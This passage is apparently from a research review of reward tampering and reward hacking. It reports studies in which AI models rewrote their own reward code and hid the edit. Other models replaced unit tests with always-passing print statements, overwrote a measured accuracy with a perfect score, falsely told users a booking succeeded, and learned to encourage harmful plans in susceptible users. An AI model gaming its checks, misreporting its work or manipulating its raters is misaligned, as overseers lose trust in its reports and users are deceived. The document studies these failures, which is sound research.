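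Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the best possible reinforcement learner behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to survive, because the delusion box already guarantees it full reward and it only has to keep its code from being changed. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, considers the box, for reinforcement learners, a precise analogy to the rats that pressed a bar for electric current, because in both cases an action directly increases the reward.

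One proposed solution is a *history-based reward*, where the reward function takes as input the full record of the agent's actions and observations instead of only the latest image. In the grid, this record would include the agent's visit to the special tile just before the diamonds appeared, so the function could withhold the reward. But the function must be able to detect tampering from the record, and designers can't list every form tampering might take.

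Another answer is a *belief-based reward*, which follows Hibbard's earlier proposal to score the agent's model of the world instead of the image. Even with a fake picture over the lens, the agent has to know where the real goal area is to reach it, and a reward based on that knowledge gives nothing for fake diamonds.

Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent's internal picture of the world is hard for people to read and can change as the agent learns. They add that it may contain no clear boundary between "a diamond" and "something that looks like a diamond through this camera", so the reward could end up attached to the wrong concept. The reward must also depend on what the agent currently believes about the future, not on what it will believe later. Otherwise the agent could gain by making its future self believe that the goal area is full.

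When asked where the delusion box belongs in his scheme, Demski agreed that it isn't quite the easy problem or the hard problem, and suggested that it has its own easy and hard forms. In the easy form, the agent's model represents the box as a delusion box, so a reward based on the model gives no credit for entering it. The hard form arises because no model of the world is perfect, so something that works like a delusion box may look to the agent like ordinary success.

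A comparison from number theory shows why this could be hard to fix. The Fermat test quickly checks whether a number is prime. Almost every number that passes is prime, but a few others, called Carmichael numbers, also pass. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* imagines people who notice that random numbers often pass the test and explain this with the idea of a prime. If they then search for numbers that pass and also meet some extra requirement, they may find Carmichael numbers. Similarly, smiling faces on a camera usually mean happy people, but an AI system searching for feasible actions that produce smiling faces may find ones that tamper with the camera. The problem is worst if nobody can efficiently tell the two causes apart.

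### When does influencing a person count as tampering?

An agent can also falsify the information that a person uses to rate its replies. The 2019 version describes a real case in which a robot that was supposed to grab an object placed its hand so that, to a non-expert, it only looked as if it were holding the object. Everitt and colleagues list this as RF-input tampering. If the ratings then train a reward function, it could equally be feedback tampering, depending on whether we treat the person as the reward function or as the source of its training data.

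The larger difficulty is that almost everything an assistant does affects the person who rates it. In the grid, the designers can label one tile "user" and another "parameter", but a conversation has no such labels. Consider six things that the budget assistant might do to get a higher rating:

- Informing: it explains how inflation erodes savings, and the user comes to value advice on the subject.
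- Framing: it reports that 94% of spending was within budget, instead of that 6% was over.
- Omitting: it leaves out the overdrawn account.
- Flattering: it praises small successes, truthfully, every week, until the user is content with less.
- Lying: it claims to have paid off the overdraft.
- Coercing: it threatens to hold back next month's bills unless the rating is 10.

The designers might rely on any of several conditions to make the ratings good evidence. The table shows which conditions each action would meet.

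| Action | No threats | No false statements | Same rating after reading the full accounts | User's standards unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Framing | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Omitting | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Flattering | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lying | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Coercing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Designers who require only truthful statements would catch the lie but miss the omission. If they also require that the user would give the same rating after reading the accounts, they catch the omission but still miss the threat, since a frightened user gives a 10 with or without reading them. The flattery is the hardest to catch, because a user who has learned to be content with less will stay content after reading every page. Requiring the user's standards to stay the same would rule out the flattery, but also explaining inflation.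 Informing and flattering have the same entries in every column, so designers need a further condition about which changes to someone's standards are acceptable.

That condition can't come from the decision problem. Imagine a second company whose product has the same states, actions, probabilities and ratings. Its customers keep their accounts in order but worry about them constantly, and they have asked for an assistant that will help them be content with less. Frequent praise lowers their standards and raises their ratings, just as it does for the first company's users. This corrupts the first company's evidence about whether the budget is any good, but it is the service the second company's customers asked for. An agent that maximizes ratings would behave identically in both cases, and no analysis of its incentives would show which company had a tampering problem.

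### Can a definition of manipulation settle it?

A general definition of manipulation might replace the designers' conditions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, find that existing accounts depend on four factors: whether the system has an incentive to change the person, whether it acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Their own definition leaves out harm and counts a system as manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. The words "as if" let them apply the definition to behaviour without claiming that machines have intentions in the way people do.

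The definition handles lying and omission well, because in both cases the assistant could gain by changing the user's beliefs, and the method fails if the user sees what it is doing. It also gives a reason to separate flattering from informing, since someone who explains inflation can be open about why they are explaining it. Any report of the spending has to put the figures in some order, so framing is manipulative only if the assistant chooses the order for its effect on the user. Evaluators can't tell this from one reply, but they could check whether the assistant keeps choosing the flattering figure when nobody will rate the answer.

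However, some tampering falls outside the definition. Coercion is excluded because a threat is an open attempt to change what someone does, not a covert one, but it still ruins the ratings as evidence. Disclosure can also take influence outside the definition. Suppose the assistant announces that it has learned to give praise because praise raises its ratings. The influence is no longer covert, but the user may still enjoy the praise and give a 9. The ratings would then fail to measure the quality of the budget, even though the assistant isn't manipulating anyone under the definition.

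Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, avoid the need to classify actions. Designers mark some parts of the state as *delicate*, meaning that the agent shouldn't use them as a means to an end. Training then gives the agent credit only for the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate parts. If $a$ is the agent's behaviour, $a_0$ some default behaviour, and $Z(a)$ the delicate state that results from $a$, the change to the objective is

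$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(a, Z(a))\big] \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(a, Z(a_0))\big]$$

The agent receives the reward that its behaviour would have earned if the delicate state had developed as it would under the default.

This works well on the earlier three-step example, in which lowering a user's expectations earned a total of 20.39, compared with 18.97 for honest replies. Suppose the designers mark the user's standards as delicate and take honest replies as the default. The last two ratings are then those a user with unchanged standards would give, which are 7 each instead of 9 if the work is equally good. Lowering expectations now earns 5 + 6.3 + 5.67 = 16.97, less than honest replies earn.

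The agent no longer gains by changing the user's standards, but it may still change them by accident. It has no reason to avoid this, because its reward doesn't reflect the damage. The method therefore suits things that stay fairly stable unless deliberately changed. It also needs a causal model good enough to predict how the user's standards would have developed under the default, which no one can observe once the agent has done something else.

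Marking a variable as delicate also blocks good influence along with bad. Suppose a user would rate a reply 6. A clear explanation of the accounts would raise the rating to 8 by improving the user's understanding, and a lie would raise it to 9. If the user's beliefs are delicate, the explanation and the lie both score 6, and the assistant has no reason to give the explanation. If they aren't, the lie scores higher. The designers could mark only false beliefs as delicate, but then they would need a way to tell, without relying on the user, which of the user's beliefs about the accounts are false.

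## Do trained agents aim at their reward, and do they corrupt the machinery to get it?

The incentive analysis so far assumes an agent that works out which actions will bring the most reward and takes them. In a 2011 paper, Dewey treats this as true of reinforcement learners by definition. If he is right, any trained network that could reach its reward function would have a reason to rewrite it. But training only makes a network behave in ways that earned reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the network needn't aim at the reward. If so, a path in a causal influence diagram may show an opportunity that real systems aren't inclined to take.

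### What reward does to a network

A training rule makes the disagreement concrete. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a method for training language models. The network writes several replies to the same prompt $x$, and each reply $i$ earns a total reward $r_i$. Training then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_i \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

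Here $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th word or word fragment of reply $i$, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the network gave it, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the budget assistant writes four replies and the user rates them 9, 7, 7 and 5. The values of $A_i$ are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so training makes the first reply more probable and the last one less probable. The ratings set the direction and size of the adjustment, but the network never receives them as input, and the rule doesn't require it to have a concept of a rating.

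Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, concludes that reward is a tool for shaping the network, not the network's goal. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as recognizing rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns that the button exists and what it does. Training has never strengthened any computation about getting the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason why the robot would seize it. A robot that steers towards tidy rooms would even have a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to press buttons and ignore rubbish. He thinks people mostly avoid wireheading for the same reason.

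Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. He argues that selecting for high reward doesn't necessarily produce one. Evolution, for example, selected for genetic fitness and produced animals that care about other things. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal, reaching red objects, and getting reward.

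The standard agent in the rocks and diamonds game stepped on the tiles that changed its reward. Proofs that a learner will find the best policy assume that it explores widely enough, which is possible in a small grid. Turner points out that an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so those proofs are of little use for predicting how the systems people build will behave. He accepts that AIXI would take control of its reward, because it is defined to maximize reward.

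He also limits his claim to "model-free policy gradient" methods, such as GRPO, which adjust the network's behaviour directly, without a component that plans by predicting reward. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on technology, argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question asking for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

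### Whether feedback could ever correct such an agent

A commenter on Demski's 2017 write-up applies the same view to his easy and hard problems, arguing that both rest on mistaking reward for the agent's goal, and on consulting human judgment as a black box when training could instead build good values into the agent. The commenter thinks RLHF, done skilfully, should be enough to do that.

In his reply, Demski gives up Dewey's premise that reinforcement learners try to control their reward by definition, and calls it a false explanation of why wireheading is a concern. He worries that if a network does aim at the feedback process, training can't discourage it. As with the mislabelled bridges, a network that aims at high ratings will earn ratings at least as high as an equally competent one that aims at a correct budget.

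The commenter answers that the timing of reward matters too. Suppose an agent comes to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training. By the time it learns that there is a reward, it already earns most of it through existing habits. Training then has little left to correct, so the updates that might have made the agent value reward itself are close to zero.

Demski disagrees, though with low confidence. Under one theory of large networks, training is close to linear, so an example pushes the weights in much the same direction whenever it arrives. All the hypotheses about where reward comes from would then be present from the start, and the order of the evidence would matter little. He suspects this is truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. He also grants that fixing some goals early, before a system can reason about its training, might prevent failures, but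 he has trouble imagining powerful tools for doing this.

The commenter objects that the linear picture proves too much. If an agent that valued diamonds learned about its training and set its learning rate to zero, it would keep that goal whatever feedback came later. The exchange ends with this objection. Demski sees training as choosing between hypotheses about the source of reward, while the commenter sees it as strengthening whatever computations came before the reward.

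Language models have since weakened the argument from timing, because they are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that chase it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reward-directed reasoning may therefore already be there for reinforcement learning to strengthen. Turner now accepts this and considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer unless someone deliberately trains or instructs it to be one. He would concede if a published result showed a system without such training or instructions choosing reward over the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and acting on the reward signal itself.

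### An agent that plans and has to guess its goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider a more capable agent that plans in an unknown environment and must learn its goal from reward. Suppose people send the agent a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them, without telling it what that is. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that", since every satisfying event it has seen came with a reward. It then has a reason to take control of how the reward reaches it.

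Cohen and Hutter write in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. In the University of Oxford's summary, *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent outcompetes people for resources such as energy, leaving none for growing food.

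The argument depends on four conditions. The agent has to plan towards a goal it has inferred from reward, which Turner doubts that trained networks do. It must also lack a strong prior preference for the intended goal over the rival, since both fit the data equally well. It needs a wide enough range of actions to interfere, which a program that can only move chess pieces doesn't have. Finally, it must be able to overcome people who try to stop it. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* states this assumption as the claim that a sufficiently advanced agent is likely to beat a suboptimal one in any game that can be won.

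Cohen and colleagues also discuss remedies and their concerns about them. The remedies include shortening the agent's time horizon, training it to imitate people, making it risk-averse, having it infer goals from human behaviour, and quantilization, in which the agent picks at random from the better actions instead of always taking the best.

### What language models do with their own scoring code

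Language models can edit code, so researchers can put the scoring code within a model's reach and see whether the model changes it. In an early test, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work appeared finished. Finally, they gave the model a copy of its own reward code and the opportunity to edit it. They never trained it on this last task.

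The model rewrote its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, about one in 730, and in seven of those it also altered a file to hide what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials. Denison and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour. Training with a preference model that gives higher scores to helpful, honest and harmless replies didn't significantly change the rate. Training away the political flattery reduced the rate substantially, but not to zero.

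Rewarding a model for small deceptions can lead it to tamper with its reward without being trained to do so. This rarely happened here, even though Denison and colleagues had told the model that it was in training and given it a private scratchpad for planning. Turner thinks the result supports his view, because the model left an obviously editable reward function alone in more than 99.8% of trials.

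Tampering becomes much more common when training rewards it directly. Wu and Tang trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems. A solution earned 0.5 points if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt mentioned this.

Many attempts rewrote the tests from the first training step, but most failed because the new tests still contained checks that the models' own solutions couldn't pass. After about ten steps, the models went back to solving the problems honestly, but they seldom succeeded on medium and hard problems. From about step 25 they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that always passed, and this soon became the dominant behaviour. Each model showed the same pattern in five training runs with different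 random seeds.

Whether and how soon the models went back to tampering depended on how often honest solutions earned reward. With easier problems, Phi kept solving them and never went back to tampering, while Llama solved fewer and did go back. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models went back sooner.

A model could produce these results without aiming at reward. GRPO makes above-average attempts more probable, so once honest attempts seldom beat the average, any rewrite that worked would become more common. Wu and Tang also searched the models' internal activity for signs of three concepts: taking a shortcut, deceiving an evaluator, and knowing that an evaluator will check the work. The shortcut signal tracked the tampering most closely, which they read as opportunism more than a strategy directed at the evaluator. They gave the models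 this access as a stress test, and they acknowledge that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler than their own remedy, which penalizes attempts with a strong shortcut signal during training.

Some systems have this access by design. A self-improving agent repeatedly rewrites its own harness, the program that runs its language model, supplies the model's tools and often scores and records its results. The system keeps the versions that score well. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, had a language model inspect the released records of five such systems. It flagged at least one suspect edit in 84.6% of rewriting rounds for ADAS, 73.6% for HyperAgents, 63.1% for DGM, 29.6% for ScientistOne and 18.3% for AFlow. Some of the suspect edits stayed in the line of versions that led to the best agent.

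Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a large, mostly harmless change containing two lines that overwrite the measured accuracy with a perfect score before saving it. But their rates cover more than reward tampering, because they count any edit that breaks one of seven obligations, including keeping records complete and staying within permitted data, whatever its purpose and whether or not it raised the score. Nobody had verified which real edits were tampering, so they tested the auditor on edits they had planted, each paired with a harmless one in the same place. It classified 89.6% correctly. This makes the large differences between systems believable, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

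### When reward rises and the task suffers

An agent can also do badly on the task without touching its scoring code. The AI Safety Gridworlds are small grid games in which the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures what the designers care about. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned them into text games for language models. Without any training on the games, both leading and mid-sized models earned high observed reward but did poorly on the hidden score. Some behaviour that looked safe came from models misunderstanding the game.

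Reinforcement learning then widened the gap. The models were already competent enough to find a strategy that earned reward, and they settled on it before discovering a safer one. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that better exploration, or better ways of assigning credit to actions, may not be enough to fix this. Their result mostly concerns gaming a flawed reward, and it fits Turner's account that training reinforces whatever already works.

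In Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), the agents could interfere with the reward more directly. They played a game in which they had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They were rewarded for finishing and for satisfying four artificial drives: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door. Metoyer used an automated search to test many candidate strengths for these drives and kept a set that helped agents learn. He then added an action, unavailable during the search, that instantly satisfied all four drives.

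| Measure | Without the reset action | With the reset action |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs that solved the game | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Average success over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Reward from the drives, per episode | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Share of steps spent on the reset, last tenth of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

Agents without drives averaged 0.286 on the same game, so drives the agent could satisfy by resetting were worse than none. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the reset is RF-input tampering because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input.

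The agents didn't behave like ideal reward maximizers, though. The drives can give at most about 0.64 reward per episode, and pressing the reset once at the start gives all of it. A maximizer would press once and then finish the game to collect the other reward, but most of the agents never learned to finish. Late in training, the agents pressed the reset less often than an agent choosing at random among the seven available actions, which would press it 14.3% of the time. Their choices also remained fairly random. The easy reward may have drowned out the signals that would have taught them the game, though Metoyer didn't test this. He tried the reset on one small game with one set of drives, so the size of the collapse may not carry over to other settings. He advises designers to select a reward in environments that include the exploits they can foresee, because selection can't act against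 a failure that never occurs there.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

None of these experiments can show what a model is aiming at, because a habit that happens to earn reward and a plan to get reward can produce the same behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's work, such as a reward model.

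Their method trains two copies of the same model on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy reads that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and that the developer prefers ordinary loops. The other reads the reverse. Both copies then get the same programming tasks, which don't ask for either style. For a feature $f$, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

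where $G_f$ means that the grader is said to reward the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ that the developer is said to prefer its opposite. Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

The documents need to describe a conflict between what the grader likes and what users like. If they described only the grader's preferences, a model might start using comprehensions because it inferred that users like them too, or just because the documents mentioned them.

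Højmark and colleagues applied the test to several stages of a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow over the run. When the test set two other parties against each other, such as the user and the developer, the gap stayed comparatively flat and close to zero. Reinforcement learning had therefore made the model more sensitive to its grader in particular, not to authority in general.

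Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish the task without it. The early model was about equally honest whichever belief the documents had given it. The late model's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task at any cost. A good result on an honesty test might therefore show only that the model expected honesty to earn a good grade.

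The team checked the measure on models whose dispositions they knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flawed rewards. That version had a gap of 86 points, against 33 for the original. The team also trained three models, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model's gaps favoured the party it had been trained to please.

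In one example, a model late in training received a request for a random odd number, along with what looked like stray data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader, ignored the request and answered 4.

This result is hard to reconcile with the view that trained networks have no particular interest in reward. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other goal. The result also doesn't meet Turner's test, because preferring the grader's style of loop isn't tampering. It does show a model acting on its beliefs about what earns reward, and a model with that disposition could gain by influencing a human grader.

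### How artificial the experiments are

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of behaviours that could help AI systems escape human control. Three of the authors scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole behaviour, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment.

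Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence on reward hacking to be "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not how likely the behaviour is. The rating rests on two studies, Denison's and one of reasoning models that gamed their tasks. They gave Denison's study a caution on all three questions because its training sequence was artificial and might never arise naturally. None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. Uuk and colleagues consider it settled that models can behave this way, but still an open question whether models would do so under natural conditions.

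Their evidence covers systems released up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the newer measurements of reward-seeking and the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to the evaluation organisation METR, the agents apparently did this more to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked than to steal the answers.

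## Do models trained on human approval learn to mislead the people who rate them?

In Højmark and colleagues' experiments, the model had only read about the grader. Human evaluators can also be misled, and evidence of this can support three different claims. Suppose the budget assistant, after months of training on ratings, no longer mentions the overdrawn account. The claim about *selection* is that replies without the account earned higher ratings, so training made them more common. The claim about *intent* is that the assistant also keeps track of what the user believes and leaves the account out so that the user won't find out. The claim about *lasting change* is that the user has come to care less about overdrafts, and would still care less if a friend showed them the accounts.

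Selection can happen without intent, and both can happen without lasting change in the rater. Each claim also needs different evidence. To show selection, researchers need to check replies without relying on the raters. To show intent, they have to examine the model's internal workings or vary the information it has about the rater. To show lasting change, they have to go back to the raters later.

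### Rewarding what the rater can see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when the evaluator sees only part of what happened. Let $\vec{s}$ be everything that happened during a task, $G(\vec{s})$ its true total reward, and $\vec{o}$ the part that the evaluator saw. The evaluator has to guess the rest, and $B(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{o})$ is the probability they give to each possible course of events $\vec{s}\,'$. Their estimate of the reward is then

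$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \sum_{\vec{s}\,'} B(\vec{s}\,' \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}\,')$$

The evaluator's choice between two attempts depends on these estimates through the same logistic formula as in ordinary reward modelling. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$, and training finds the policy whose results look best to the evaluator.

Lang and colleagues give the example of an agent that installs software and can hide the error messages. The budget assistant could do the same with a difficult payment. Suppose the payment goes through half the time. A successful payment is worth 6, a reported failure is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −6 because the user finds out too late. Not trying is worth 0. A successful payment always appears in the log, so if the log is empty, the user thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance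 that it never tried. The user therefore values an empty log at −1.2.

| What the assistant does | True value | Value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.2 |
| Tries and reports any failure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tries and hides any failure | 0 | 2.4 |

Training on this user's ratings favours hiding failures. That would change only if the user, on seeing an empty log, thought the chance of a hidden failure was more than five in six.

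The general result has a short proof. Let $J$ be a policy's expected true reward and $J_{\text{obs}}$ its expected reward as the evaluator sees it. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the reward, and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose training produces a policy that looks better than the best policy but is worse. Its $J_{\text{obs}}$ is higher and its $J$ is lower, so the left side is larger, and the right side must be too. That means $E^+$ is higher, $E^-$ is lower, or both. Lang and colleagues call the rise in $E^+$ *deceptive inflation*. In the payment example, $E^+$ rises from 0 to 2.4.

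They call the fall in $E^-$ *overjustification*, which means giving up real value to make good work visible. Their example is a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it describing last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but there is no time left to discuss what to do next, which would have been a better use of the hour.

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator whose way of guessing never changes, so it doesn't cover lasting changes in the evaluator. It doesn't show intent either, because a policy counts as deceptive inflation if the evaluator overestimates its results, whatever the model represents. The experiments were small simulations with artificial evaluators, in which the agent's behaviour switched almost exactly where the theory predicted.

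Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning system information about the evaluator's beliefs. In three of four tests where ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour, this version chose the best behaviour, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed the other test because the log of a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so no comparison could reveal how the evaluator valued each case. Outside a simulation, designers would also have to find out what each evaluator believes when they see an empty log.

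### Approval that rises without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real raters. One model chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and another wrote programs. The researchers could check the work without relying on the raters, because other readers had settled the correct answers to the questions with no time limit and each programming problem came with about 34 tests.

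Thirty-five freelancers rated answers about the passages, and ten students rated the programs. They had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and they earned more when they judged correctly. They rated replies from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

For the questions about passages, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One learned from people's preferences on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and the other from people's judgments of answers to such questions. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

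| | Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | Passages, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in raters' approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after RLHF | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong replies that raters accepted, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it shows how much more convincing the wrong replies became. The trained models invented statistics, picked out misleading fragments of the passage, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and could pass every test a rater wrote.

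Most raters made more errors on the trained model's replies than on the earlier ones (71% and 76% of raters in the two passage conditions, and 90% for the programs). The same people judged both sets, so the difference comes from the replies and isn't evidence that the raters had changed. These raters supplied none of the reward. The models had learned to satisfy automatic stand-ins for human judgment, and what they learned also led people to make more errors.

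The most serious challenge to the study concerns its training setup. For their paper *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and found that the training program cut the passages off after a few hundred words. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 86–88% as insufficient. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument from the model being trained, not the passage. The model being trained therefore seldom had enough information to answer correctly, and the reward model had no way to tell whether its answers were correct.

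When Chandna and colleagues ran the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model chose the same letter on about 98% of questions. They then gave the whole passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and made some smaller changes. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

Chandna and colleagues also tried the newer model with the old cuts. Accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result partly depended on the older model or other details of the setup. However, Wen and colleagues' finding only requires approval to rise while accuracy doesn't. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know whether people would have found the newer model's arguments more convincing. They also retrained models for only one of the three conditions.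 In the programming task, they found that the setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length. This may have encouraged dense code, but they didn't test that.

Wen's team replies to the critique in its forum version, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who don't have time to check it. They stand by the claim that the deception was unintended, but allow that "intentionality is a spectrum". A reader objects that their paper presented its setup as ordinary practice, and that papers citing it took it that way.

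A reward model that can't see the passage is an extreme case of Lang and colleagues' evaluator, who has to judge from appearances. If the model being trained also mostly can't do the task honestly, training can improve little except how its answers look. Given the critique, Wen and colleagues' study shows that training under those conditions can produce answers that deceive careful people who are paid to be right. It doesn't show that RLHF does this by default, and giving both models the whole passage seems to remove much of the problem for this task.

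Raters often lack the time to check, though. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that someone has to check an answer to tell whether it is sourced or only looks sourced, and that preference collection usually skips this step because it is expensive.

### Training on users' ratings

Companies can also train on ratings from their users, as the budget assistant's company does. These ratings cost nothing to collect, and the model usually has some information about the user.

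In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to rate the assistant badly when it mentioned the error. After training, the assistant told them that the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is deceptive inflation in Lang and colleagues' sense.

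In other settings, the assistant's behaviour did not depend on hidden information. When users wanted support for taking drugs or committing theft and rated it highly, the assistant learned to encourage them. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

Real users usually wouldn't all reward replies that encourage harmful plans, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the simulated users susceptible. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the assistant learned to recognize them from details about their character and encouraged them in those plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't distinguish the trained model from the original.

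Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, remove conversations it judged harmful from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the assistant began steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

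The study gives good evidence that training selects for misleading behavior when the ratings are exploitable. But Williams and colleagues chose how the simulated users would rate, and they acknowledge that one of their settings is unrealistic. In that setting, users who took the assistant's bad advice then had a good experience and rated the assistant more highly. The researchers respond that models learn through training to identify susceptible users even when there are very few of them. They could not test this on real people because of ethics and cost.

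The closest thing to a test with real users was accidental. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited this behaviour.

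Users' approval also helped the update pass its review. OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases checked for flattery, and it released the update based on the users' reaction. The same kind of judgment was used to train the model and then to evaluate it, so the evaluation could miss faults that this judgment had introduced in training.

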